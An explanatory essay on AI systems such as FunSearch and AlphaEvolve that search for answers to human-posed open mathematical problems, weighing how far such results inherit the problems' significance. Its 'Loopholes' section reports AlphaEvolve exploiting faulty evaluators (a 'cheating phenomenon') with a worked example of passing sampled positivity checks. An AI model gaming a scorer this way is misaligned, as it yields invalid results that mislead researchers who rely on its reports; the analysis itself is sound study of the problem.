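# Borrowing significance from human-posed open problems in AI mathematical search

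## How a recognized open problem becomes a search target

In mathematics, an open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered. Since about 2021, researchers have applied several AI systems to open problems in the same basic way. A person picks a problem and writes a short program that scores each proposed answer. The AI system then proposes thousands or millions of answers, searching for a better score. Researchers mostly pick recognized problems, which people who know the field already consider worth answering.

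That choice saves a great deal of trouble, because nobody has to tell the machine what makes mathematics worth doing. If the search succeeds, the result has borrowed significance: it matters because people had already judged that its problem did. (Significance here means how much a result matters to mathematics or its uses. A result can be correct, new and hard to find and still have very little of it.)

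Three systems come up repeatedly. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, used trial and reward to train a neural network to build graphs (points connected by edges) that disprove conjectures. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites short programs that generate mathematical objects. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, which rewrites whole files of code and also handles engineering problems.

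### Four points on a tic-tac-toe board

The cap set problem is a good first example because a small case of it fits on a tic-tac-toe board. Davis and Maclagan draw it this way in *The Card Game Set*. If the rows and columns are numbered 0, 1 and 2, each square is a point with two coordinates. Three points form a line when, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. (Equivalently, the values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3.) This rule gives tic-tac-toe's eight winning lines and four more that wrap around the edges, such as (0,1), (1,2), (2,0). A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest number of points it can have.

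The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. None has a coordinate equal to 2, so no three of them can be all different in a coordinate. To form a line, three of them would have to agree in both coordinates, which would make them the same point. An explicit object offered as an answer, or as part of one, is called a construction. This one proves a lower bound of 4 on the maximum size. Gijswijt (2019) points out that the same construction works in any dimension $n$, where the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set of size $2^n$.

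Showing that 5 is impossible takes a different kind of work, and Davis and Maclagan do it by contradiction. Suppose a cap set had five points. Each of the three rows is a line and so holds at most two of the points, which means the rows must hold two, two and one. Four lines pass through the point that is alone in its row. One of them is the row itself, which contains none of the other four points, so those four must lie on the remaining three lines, and two of the points must share a line. Together with the lone point they fill that line, which contradicts the assumption. So 4 is also an upper bound, and the problem in dimension 2 is closed.

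In higher dimensions, the lower and upper bounds on the size of a cap set can differ for a long time. The maximum sizes for dimensions 1 to 6 are 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. When Davis and Maclagan wrote, dimension 6 was still open: an explicit cap set had 112 points, and an argument from Fourier analysis showed that no cap set could have more than 114. Gijswijt's table has the exact value for dimension 6 and a question mark for dimension 7. For any maximization problem, a system that proposes constructions can raise the lower bound but cannot reduce the upper bound.

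A conjecture is a statement that somebody has proposed as true and nobody has proved. Suppose someone saw the first two values, 2 and 4, and conjectured that the maximum is always $2^n$, which would make it 8 in dimension 3. But the nine points $(x, y, x^2+y^2)$, where $x$ and $y$ each run through 0, 1 and 2 and $x^2+y^2$ is replaced by its remainder after division by 3, contain no line. They are a counterexample, an object that violates the conjecture, and one counterexample proves a conjecture false.

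### From question to score

The evaluator is the program that checks a candidate and gives it a number, called the score. FunSearch's evaluator for cap sets is a few lines of code. It returns the number of points in the candidate if the candidate contains no line, and otherwise returns no score. On the tic-tac-toe board, it would give the four-point set described above a score of 4 and reject every set of five.

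Candidates are easy to check even though good ones are hard to find. In dimension 8, a candidate with 500 points has about 125,000 pairs, and each pair determines the one point that would complete its line, so the evaluator only has to look up whether that point is in the set. A computer can do all these lookups almost instantly. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space in that dimension at around $3^{1600}$, which is far too large to try every possibility. They built FunSearch for problems with this imbalance.

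A conjecture is either true or false, but it usually involves a quantity that a search program can use as a score. For the toy conjecture above, the score is the size of a cap set in dimension 3, and the program has to find one larger than 8. Wagner did the same with real conjectures. One of them states that the sum of two quantities of a graph never drops below a certain threshold. He used the sum as the score and had the program lower it until it fell below the threshold.

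Some open problems are hard to turn into search targets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that, to work well, FunSearch needs an efficient evaluator, a score fine enough to reflect small improvements, and a program outline with one isolated part for the system to change. They exclude proof search because they saw no clear way to score a proof attempt in enough detail.

Even a problem that fits may need some work first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One participant wanted to find the fewest hyperplanes (flat cuts through a space of many dimensions) that slice all the edges of a figure. The obvious score, the number of hyperplanes, could not guide the search, because a near miss with five scored no better than a hopeless attempt. Partial credit for slicing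 most of the edges could provide that guidance, but the participant warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through near misses and still prefer complete answers. A mathematician's judgement can therefore shape the score before the search begins, and again later, since participants rarely ran only one experiment per problem.

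### The loop

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, who ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, start their explanation from hill-climbing: make a small change, keep it if the score improves, repeat. The full loop adds a population of candidates:

1. A person chooses the problem, writes the evaluator and supplies a simple starting point.
2. The system proposes a batch of candidates.
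3. The evaluator scores each one and rejects the invalid ones.
4. The best candidates seed the next batch, and the system returns to step 2.

On the tic-tac-toe board, the loop finishes almost at once. Any three points that do not form a line leave exactly three squares free for a fourth, so a search that keeps adding points always reaches 4. Every attempt at 5 then fails, and the score stays at 4. The flat score alone does not prove that 4 is the maximum, because a search that was stuck could produce the same result. The proof requires the argument about rows and lines.

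A search that only adds points can get stuck even in dimension 3. The eight points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set, and no ninth point can be added. (Any other point has at least one coordinate equal to 2. It forms a line with two of the eight points, where one has 0 and the other has 1 wherever it has a 2, and both match it elsewhere.) A search that reaches these eight points can't get to the nine-point set without first removing some of them. This is one reason to keep a varied pool of candidates instead of a single one.

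The systems differ in what they propose and in how they use the scores. Wagner's network builds a graph one edge at a time, and training then makes the choices behind the best graphs more likely. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do program search, which means they search over programs that produce constructions. The nine-point set above illustrates the difference, since it can be written as a list of 27 coordinates or as the rule $x^2+y^2$. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that many good mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, so searching over programs may avoid a lot of messy dead ends. The best programs go back into the language model's prompt as material for the next round.

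The search component can be replaced while the problems and scoring method stay the same. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system of the same family, takes its main test problems from AlphaEvolve's list and compares several systems on them.

### Who supplies what

In a diagram in the AlphaEvolve paper, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". Bäuerle and colleagues list the human's contributions as a description of the problem in ordinary language, an initial program (typically a naive one), and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. When judging results, it helps to divide the work into three parts by separating the choice of problem from the evaluator, because they serve quite different purposes even though the same person usually provides both.

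The evaluator ensures correctness. Language models produce plausible falsehoods, but these do little harm here because the evaluator rejects any proposed cap set that isn't one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats acceptance by a reliable evaluator as strong grounds for belief, but notes that the method works only in fields that have evaluators. Those grounds depend heavily on the evaluator being reliable, and it checks only the conditions that a person wrote into it.

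Significance comes from the choice of problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give several reasons for caring about cap sets. Terence Tao once called the problem perhaps his favourite open question, it resembles a classical question about patterns in the prime numbers, mathematicians disagree about what the answer should be, and earlier progress on its upper bound led quickly to results on other problems. None of these reasons appears in the evaluator, which counts points. If the rule forbade three points whose coordinates add up to 1 instead of 0, the loop would run just as before, on a question that mathematicians don't have the same interest in. Wagner's system separates the search from the problem's significance completely, since his network gets no description of the problem, only a number at the end of each attempt. Between conjectures, he changes essentially nothing but the function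 that calculates that number.

The research organisation Epoch AI requires this separation in submissions to the Open Problems part of *FrontierMath*, its set of benchmarks for AI in mathematics. Open Problems contains only unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. According to the call for problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, a contributor must provide a verifier program, a precise problem statement for the AI system and a separate document, which the verifier does not need, on the problem's history and significance.

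By contrast, a program told only to find interesting mathematics could use a proof checker to produce true statements forever, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3, but hardly anyone would want to read them. To do better, it needs an interestingness measure, a computable stand-in for how much mathematicians would care about a statement. Somebody has to design that measure or find a way for a machine to learn it. Searching on a recognized problem avoids this difficulty. Some conjectures do come from programs, including the first one Wagner tested, which came from AutoGraphiX, a program that looks for relations between quantities of graphs. A machine-made conjecture can go into the loop exactly as a human one can, but it doesn't come with a record of people wanting to know the answer, so the result may have no significance to borrow.

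### The inheritance argument

When researchers present a high score as an important discovery, they rely on a chain of reasoning that they seldom spell out. Written in full, it has four premises:

1. The problem is significant.
2. The score measures the question as its askers intended it.
3. The gain in score is progress in the respect that made the question matter.
4. The answer delivers what people asked the question for.

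Therefore, the result is correct and significant.

This reasoning, which we can call the inheritance argument, is reconstructed from how researchers choose problems and present results, not quoted from any of them. The FunSearch paper, for instance, argues that beating the best known result on an established open problem is a clear sign that a discovery is new and did not come from the language model's training data. That argument supports the result's novelty, while the case for its significance rests on the separate list of reasons for caring about cap sets. The inheritance argument states what must be true for those reasons to apply to the new result too.

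The tic-tac-toe board shows how an evaluator can fail to match the question it was written for. If the person who writes it includes the eight ordinary winning lines but forgets the four that wrap around, the six squares off the main diagonal pass the check, and the search reports a score of 6 on a problem whose maximum is provably 4. The original question is still a good one and the program ran without a fault, but the score is for a different question.

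Even with the evaluator repaired, a gain may not help answer the question researchers care about. Some people who study cap sets mainly want to know how fast their maximum size grows with dimension. Finding a cap set in dimension 7 with one more point than the largest known would be a correct and new result, but it might not improve the known bounds on that growth rate.

A construction can also improve the right quantity without giving people what they wanted. Suppose a search had returned the nine-point set in dimension 3 as a bare list. Anyone could check that it contains no line, which is all that someone trying to refute the $2^n$ conjecture would need. The formula for the last coordinate, $x^2+y^2$, also shows why there is no line. Along a line, $x$ either stays fixed, so its three squares add up to a multiple of 3, or takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so they add up to 5. The same holds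 for $y$. The last coordinates of a line must add up to a multiple of 3, but at least one of $x$ and $y$ has to vary, so the sum here is 5 or 10 more than a multiple of 3. The same calculation shows that the idea fails with three squares, because 15 is a multiple of 3. Someone hoping for a method for higher dimensions would learn this from the formula, but could study the list for a long time without noticing it.

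## What makes a mathematical problem significant

The first premise of the inheritance argument is that the problem is significant. Other merits, such as correctness and novelty, are easy to mistake for significance. Nobody would want to read the product of two random 50-digit numbers, even if it is correct and almost certainly new, since there are more than $10^{99}$ such pairs and people have multiplied very few of them.

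Difficulty doesn't guarantee significance either. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, Hardy (1940) pointed out that a theorem can be very hard to prove and still be superficial, and thought that many theorems about whole-number solutions of equations were like that. He also discussed a fact from a book of mathematical recreations: apart from trivial cases such as 1221, the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals are 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089). Hardy considered this fit for puzzle columns, partly because it had no significant generalization. It can be extended by inserting nines in the middle of 1089, since 9 × 10989 is 98901, 9 × 109989 is 989901, and so on, but this doesn't make it more important. Many people have also learned about 8712 from Hardy's book over more than eighty years, and that hasn't made the fact important either.

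Even an interesting problem may not be significant. Hardy regarded chess problems as genuine mathematics, ingenious and often beautiful, and he knew how many people enjoyed them, but he called them unimportant because their ideas affect nothing outside chess.

AI systems can produce correct, new results in bulk. In the Live Science opinion piece *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), written while the claim was unverified, the mathematical biologist Kit Yates imagines a system proving that the square of a multiple of 2 is a multiple of 4, that the square of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 9, and so on. All these theorems follow from one line of algebra, $(dk)^2 = d^2k^2$.

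### Judging a problem before anyone has solved it

A researcher who picks an open problem for a search has to judge whether it matters before knowing the answer. Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, the Paris lecture in which he set out problems for the new century, warned that judging a problem's value in advance is difficult and often impossible, because that value ultimately depends on what mathematics gains from the problem.

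He did offer some marks of a good problem. It should be clear enough to explain to a stranger and hard enough to be tempting, but not so hard that nobody can make progress. These marks help in choosing a target, and most problems that suit a search program have them, but a question about reversed digits can have them too. The marks describe problems that attract people, which is only part of what premise 1 requires.

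Hilbert's main example shows why he was cautious. Fermat had claimed that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Hilbert called this claim very special and "apparently unimportant". While trying to prove it, Ernst Kummer had to factor numbers in larger number systems, where a number can break into primes in more than one way. A standard example, though not Kummer's own, uses numbers of the form $a + b\sqrt{-5}$ with $a$ and $b$ whole, where 6 equals both $2 \times 3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$ and none of these four factors splits further. Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" to make factorization unique again. By 1900, others had generalized the resulting law, and Hilbert placed it at the centre of number theory and noted its influence on algebra and the theory of functions.

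So Fermat's problem got much of its significance from the work that people did on it. This counts against the inheritance argument, in which significance passes from the problem to the result. Sometimes the work adds significance without solving the problem. Hilbert credited Henri Poincaré's attempt on the three-body problem (how three bodies move under each other's gravity) with producing new methods in celestial mechanics, although Poincaré only got closer to a solution.

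### Where mathematicians locate significance

Hardy called a theorem serious if it connects significant ideas, and an idea significant if it links in a natural and illuminating way to many other mathematical ideas. A serious theorem will probably have important consequences, but Hardy considered these "merely the evidence" of its seriousness and disagreed with judging mathematics by them. In his comparison, Shakespeare influenced the English language far more than the dramatist Thomas Otway did, but was the better poet because he wrote better poetry.

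This account suits premise 1 better than Hilbert's does, because the ideas in a problem's statement are there before anyone solves it. Hardy also asked for two qualities, generality and depth. The proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is not a fraction has generality, since almost the same argument works for $\sqrt{3}$, $\sqrt{5}$ and many other roots. Depth was harder to define. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the deeper ones further down. He considered Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes very important but not very deep, because its proof needs nothing beyond divisibility. He considered the prime number theorem, which gives roughly how many primes lie below a large number, much deeper, because its proof went beyond the whole numbers and used the theory of functions.

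Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg later proved the prime number theorem without those methods. In *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Davis (2015) wondered whether their proof would have changed Hardy's mind. Replying under the same title, Chow (2015) doubted that there is anything profound to say about depth, and suggested defining it relative to a particular general-purpose theorem prover. If he is right, a problem that was deep for the mathematicians who posed it could be shallow for a machine with different strengths, and we could infer little about the machine's answer from the problem's reputation for depth.

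The geometer Thurston argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that what counts is whether people come to understand mathematics better. He gives the example of people new to computers, who might print out the first 10,000 primes only to find that they didn't really want the list. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computer calculation to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. He thought the controversy over their proof had a similar cause. In his view, the critics had little doubt that the theorem was true, but wanted a proof that people could understand.

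*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that mathematicians often quote this essay without its context. Thurston was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they replied that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. That is a fair warning about how much informal understanding can replace rigour, but it gives little reason to consider the 10,000 primes significant, since they are already rigorous.

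A problem's significance also depends on who judges it. Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, contrasted mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems with those who mainly want to build theories. He observed that theory-builders often regard combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, as peripheral. Cap set problems and graph conjectures belong to combinatorics, so an expert in that field may consider them central while an equally able mathematician in another field considers them isolated puzzles.

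Gowers defended combinatorics by arguing that its important ideas are often general principles, which a theorem's statement may not reveal. His example concerns Ramsey numbers. If $N$ is large enough and every pair of $N$ points is joined by a red or blue line, then some $k$ of the points will have only one colour among them, however the colours are chosen. The smallest such $N$ is the Ramsey number $R(k)$. Erdős proved that $R(k)$ is at least $2^{k/2}$ by colouring the lines at random.

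His argument is easy to follow with six points and $k = 4$. Each line gets one of two colours by coin toss. Any four points have six lines among them, so the chance that all six match is $2/2^6$, or 1/32. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six points, so the average number of single-coloured groups of four in a random colouring is 15/32. Because this average is less than 1, at least one colouring contains no such group, so $R(4)$ is greater than 6.

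This is a weak bound on $R(4)$, whose exact value is 18. A search program that found a suitable colouring of 17 points would beat it easily. But Erdős's method works for every $k$, and mathematicians learned from it to try random choices on many other problems. According to Gowers, this is why the result is famous. It wasn't difficult, didn't have many applications, and didn't settle a long-standing open problem. A better bound on the same quantity could easily lack everything that made the original result important.

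In *What is good mathematics?*, Tao gave an open-ended list of 21 things that the phrase can mean, from solving a major problem to good teaching. He saw no general agreement about how to weigh them. He argued that the best work also belongs to a larger story that leads to more good mathematics, though it is hard to tell in advance which work will do so.

He told the story of Szemerédi's theorem, which Arana (2014) also used as a case study of mathematical depth. The theorem states that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured it, and Endre Szemerédi proved it by developing a way to approximate any very large graph with a simpler model. Other mathematicians found many unexpected uses for this tool, and three more proofs of the theorem, each from a different area. Ideas from several of these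 lines of work eventually helped Ben Green and Tao show that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of every length.

### What a correct answer takes over

People care about problems for different reasons, and a solver's result does not take all of them over equally well.

A problem's consequences are the easiest part of its significance to borrow. Erdős and Turán also made a stronger conjecture, still open when Tao wrote, that every set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. The reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity, so any valid proof of this conjecture would have settled the question about primes at once, however ugly the proof was and whether a person or a machine had found it.

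However, these consequences depend on the conjecture being true, and a counterexample would have implied nothing about the primes. A program that can only refute conjectures therefore can't establish the results people hoped to derive from them. But refutations have their own consequences, which may be just as valuable. For example, Felix Behrend constructed a fairly dense set of whole numbers with no three evenly spaced members. As Tao explains, this disproved the most ambitious of the Erdős–Turán conjectures and showed that a class of elementary methods could not prove the others.

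Practical value carries over to a correct answer just as easily, provided the improvement is large enough to matter. An engineer can use a better design without knowing where it came from. But few problems in pure mathematics are considered important because of their practical uses. Hardy noted that his two model theorems, on the primes and on $\sqrt{2}$, had no practical importance, since engineers work with approximations and every approximation is a fraction.

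When a problem is significant because it links different areas, a bare answer may or may not be enough. Hilbert mentioned the problem of the shortest line, which comes up in geometry, mechanics and the calculus of variations. When mathematicians already know of such a link, an answer in one area can be useful in another. But sometimes they hope the solution will uncover a link, and then a bare answer may disappoint them. *Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* (2015) argues that one proof of a theorem can be deeper than another because it gives a deeper explanation of why the theorem holds. In some cases, such an explanation shows that a resemblance between two apparently unrelated things is no coincidence. A list of coordinates can be a complete and correct answer without explaining the resemblance.

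Many famous problems matter because existing methods can't solve them, and an answer to such a problem has little of the problem's significance unless it brings new methods. Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem had been false and somebody in the 1830s had stumbled on a counterexample. A line of arithmetic would have settled the question, and Kummer would have had no reason to work on it. The discovery would have been a sensation, but ideal numbers might have been developed much later.

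A machine's answer to a problem can be worth considerably more if it brings new methods with it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that the model used algebraic number theory, a field that grew out of work like Kummer's. Nobody had successfully applied the field to this problem before. Mathematicians soon used related techniques on other problems, including a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

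A problem's age and its history of failed attempts are better understood as evidence of its significance. If many capable people have tried a problem and failed, current methods are probably inadequate, and a solution is more likely to contain something new. Age alone is much weaker evidence, since a question can stay open for eighty years if nobody works on it. If a routine argument then settles the question, it more likely stayed open because of neglect than difficulty.

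The name of the person who posed the problem usually ends up in the headline. Anyone who solves an Erdős problem can truthfully say so, whichever problem it is. Gowers thought that people would remember the solution of a very famous problem even if it didn't fit into an organizing framework, but he expected that only a handful of mathematicians would study such a solution in detail.

### What it means to be on a list

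The Erdős problems are a good test of premise 1 because AI researchers have used them heavily. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026) describes them as ranging from minor curiosities to central open problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that for the most part their solutions won't necessarily have broader implications. Solutions to the more obscure problems are rarely worth submitting to a journal, and later papers rarely cite them. Carlo Pagano, who worked on several of the problems with Google DeepMind, also wanted tests on questions known to be of broader interest.

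Erdős didn't treat his problems equally either. According to Quanta Magazine, he offered $10 or $25 for some and up to thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult. Because a large prize could reflect difficulty rather than importance, the prizes are an imperfect guide to significance. Bloom, who compiled the list, hoped that modern techniques would clear away many of the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. So he didn't mean a problem's inclusion to show that it was important.

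Problem 333, about sums of sets of integers, shows how little attention a listed problem may have received. At Christmas 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price believed that a language model had solved it without human help, which would have been a first for an Erdős problem. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Similarly, Google's Gemini found that a remark in a 1981 paper had settled Problem 1089, apparently without the paper's author realizing. If an answer can be in print for more than forty years without reaching the people who follow a problem, probably few people were waiting for it.

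The way AI teams use such lists makes matters worse. A team may run a system on hundreds of problems and report the ones it solves, which tend to be the easier ones. If people have worked hardest on the important problems, the easy ones still open will mostly be those that few people cared about. The solved problems in the team's report are then likely to be less significant, on average, than the problems on the list. Tao warned of something similar for whole fields, which can decline when people use one-off methods to solve unrelated problems with no common purpose.

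Mathematicians also overlook significant questions. When Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind has a particular geometric structure, most topologists considered that geometry an obscure side branch, and they took a while to see how the conjecture was useful. Earlier, he had proved so many theorems about foliations, another topic in geometry, that people advised students to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". Mathematicians left it within a few years, although Thurston thought it still had many interesting and approachable questions. A search restricted to recognized problems would have missed his conjecture at first, and might have missed those questions too.

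A supporter of the strategy can accept all this and still argue that collective human judgement is the best evidence available. Hilbert warned that nobody can reliably judge a problem in advance, but still presented a list of problems. Tao argued that every field needs a partial and changing consensus about what to value, because money, time and talent are scarce. The unit distance problem supports this argument, since mathematicians considered it deep long before a machine's answer brought in methods they could use elsewhere. Anyone who designs an interestingness measure will probably also have to check it against human judgement.

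This reply is convincing when mathematicians can say why a particular problem matters, but much less so when the only reason given is that the problem appears on a list. Even good reasons need checking against what a search can deliver. For example, one of the better reasons to care about cap sets is what followed from progress on the upper bound, and a search for constructions can't improve that bound.

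## Whether the score measures the question that was asked

Premise 2 of the inheritance argument is that the score measures the question as its askers intended it. Many questions fail this premise because nobody knows how to score partial answers to them. Others have a score that looks right but differs from the question in some detail, and a search through millions of candidates will probably find that detail.

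### What a search needs from a problem

FunSearch needs a fast evaluator because it makes so many checks. According to a table that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, it draws millions of samples from its language model, and each check can take up to 20 minutes on one processor. A million checks of that length would take one processor 38 years. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so its checks can run for hours and use many processors.

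A score that reflects small improvements reduces the number of candidates a search has to check. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and someone who learns only whether it opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicked at its correct digit, 40 tries would be enough. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best with a smooth score that it can improve gradually, and sometimes performs poorly without one.

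Finally, the answer has to be an object that a program can build and inspect, such as a set of points or a graph. A function can qualify if the search is limited to functions with a finite description, such as those that are constant on each of a fixed number of intervals. This limit may exclude the best function, but any function the search finds can still prove a valid bound.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) reviewed what people had to supply to FunSearch and concluded, in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, that the system in its form at the time suited only "a very limited category of mathematical problems". Georgiev and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, but most of these could still be stated as bounds on some number.

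Much of mathematics can't be established by finding a single candidate. An impossibility result, such as the proof that no five points on the tic-tac-toe board form a cap set, is about every possible candidate. A single example can't prove a general theorem either. Erdős's bound on Ramsey numbers holds for every $k$, but each colouring concerns only one value of $k$.

Definitions and theories are even harder to measure with a score. A program that scored attempts to solve Fermat's equation would have given Kummer no hint of ideal numbers, since every attempt fails. The value of a theory also becomes clear over decades, through what other people manage to do with it.

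### One side of the bound

Cap set constructions can only raise a lower bound on the maximum size of a cap set, while in problems where the unknown quantity is a minimum, a construction can only reduce an upper bound.

For example, Georgiev and colleagues tried a problem about the sum of two numbers chosen independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2. The density of the sum has a peak, and the problem is to find how low that peak can be. If every number in the interval is equally likely, the peak has height 2, so the answer is at most 2. Any other distribution also gives an upper bound. The best previously known distribution gave 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve found one that gave 1.5032.

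The proof of the known lower bound, 1.28, covers every possible distribution, so AlphaEvolve's new distribution doesn't affect that bound. Someone else later tried several other optimization methods and found nothing better than 1.5032. This is some evidence that 1.5032 is close to the best possible, but those methods could all fail to find the same better distribution.

Mathematicians can sometimes make upper bounds searchable by finding an argument that turns an object into a bound. On the tic-tac-toe board, the three rows cover all nine squares and each row holds at most two squares of a cap set, so a cap set has at most 6 squares. The object here is the list of rows, and a program could search for better lists of lines. But covering nine squares takes at least three lines, so this kind of argument can never give an upper bound below 6, although the true maximum is 4.

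*Towards Solving the Gilbert-Pollak Conjecture via Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a real conjecture about networks. Connecting the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 takes a length of 2 along the sides, but only $\sqrt{3}$ with an extra junction in the middle, a ratio of about 0.866. The conjecture is that no set of points in the plane gives a lower ratio. A single set of points can only show that the ratio gets that low, whereas a lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every set. The researchers showed that two kinds of geometric lemma are enough to build a function that verifies such a bound, then had a language model propose lemmas as code. The search could work on the lower bound only because people had first worked out which kinds of lemma to look for.

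### Proofs as candidates

With formal proof checking, a search can establish impossibility results and general theorems as well as find objects. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures.

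Lean's kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, so it rejects a proof with one faulty step just as it rejects nonsense. Error messages can help a language model repair the step, but they don't measure how close the attempt was to a correct proof.

This makes hill-climbing difficult without ruling out success. In early trials on 100 randomly chosen open statements from the collection, three AI systems with modest budgets solved none. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved, 13 of them with formal proofs by AI systems or people. (For another three, they discovered that the answer was already in the literature.)

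In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) show that some proofs can be scored by a number in the theorem, such as an upper bound on a constant. They illustrate this with Archimedes' method for $\pi$. Half the perimeter of a regular polygon with $2^{n+2}$ sides, inscribed in a circle of radius 1, falls short of $\pi$ by less than $\kappa/4^n$ for some constant $\kappa$, and a smaller $\kappa$ is better. A simple proof uses the inequalities $\sin x > x - x^3/4$ and $\pi < 4$, and gives $\kappa = 1$. If an AI agent replaces the first inequality with the sharper $\sin x > x - x^3/6$, the rest of the proof still works and $\kappa$ drops to 2/3. Replacing $\pi < 4$ with $\pi < 3.2$ as well would lower $\kappa$ to about 0.34.

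Li and colleagues used this method on Grothendieck's constant, which measures how far an easily computed approximation can be from the true answer for a class of hard optimization problems. In the 1970s, Jean-Louis Krivine proved an upper bound of about 1.78221. Other mathematicians later showed that the constant is strictly smaller, without saying by how much. Li and colleagues first worked out that the existing argument lowers the bound by about $10^{-32}$, and their system then increased that reduction to $10^{-17}$. So a search can improve the side of a bound that can't be improved by constructing an example.

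The search depended heavily on an existing human proof. Li and colleagues had written out its structure in Lean as a network of lemmas, so the agent could sharpen one lemma and see the effect on the final number. When they gave the agent only the published bound on another constant, Korenblum's, without the lemmas, it wrote 5,646 lines of Lean that passed every check without improving the bound. With the lemmas, the system raised the lower bound from 0.3554 to 0.356565. They ran each configuration only once. Somebody else has since reached 0.4263 by a different method, which suggests that a search confined to one proof can miss much larger improvements.

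### Loopholes

Even when a problem has a suitable score, the evaluator may accept invalid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the problem's set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One common fault was an evaluator that checked a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at selected points.

Suppose an evaluator should accept only functions that are positive everywhere from 0 to 1, but it checks only the multiples of 0.1. Consider

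$$f(x) = (x - 0.05)^2 - 0.001.$$

The function passes the check because its value is 0.0015 at 0 and 0.1 and larger at the other checked points. But at 0.05, which is not checked, its value is −0.001.

A person choosing functions for other reasons might never run into this gap, but optimizing the score can lead a search straight to it. Suppose the candidates are the functions $(x-0.05)^2 - c$, and a larger $c$ gets a better score. The true condition allows only negative values of $c$. The faulty check allows every $c$ below 0.0025, so the search will climb towards 0.0025, and all its best candidates will be invalid. This is "cheating" only in a figurative sense, since the program keeps whatever scores well. As Ernest Davis points out, FunSearch doesn't give its language model a description of the problem, so the model can't detect a mismatch between the score and the question.

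More sample points don't solve the problem. Checking every multiple of 0.01 would catch $f$, which is −0.0001 at 0.02. But $(x-0.005)^2 - 0.00001$ would pass this finer check, even though it is negative at 0.005.

Interval arithmetic is a better remedy because it calculates with whole ranges of numbers. When $x$ is between 0 and 0.1, $x - 0.05$ is between −0.05 and 0.05, and its square is between 0 and 0.0025, so $f(x)$ is between −0.001 and 0.0015. This range includes negative numbers, so the evaluator can't accept $f$. For $(x-0.05)^2 + 0.001$, the range is 0.001 to 0.0035, which proves the function is positive at every point from 0 to 0.1.

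Li and colleagues used interval arithmetic for the numerical parts of their proofs. Lean is slow at such calculations, so they entered the results as assumptions and certified them with separate software called Arb. Their bounds therefore depend on Arb as well as Lean, and on each assumption matching what Arb calculated. Interval arithmetic also can't detect a wrongly coded condition. In the faulty tic-tac-toe example, it would have verified the wrong condition, that the six squares avoid the eight ordinary winning lines.

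### Scores that stand in for the question

Researchers sometimes deliberately use a score that differs from the question, because a score that measures it directly would guide the search poorly. Georgiev and colleagues tried a problem about arranging cylinders so that they touch. They could have scored each arrangement by counting the contacts, but a continuous score based on distances made the search faster and more successful.

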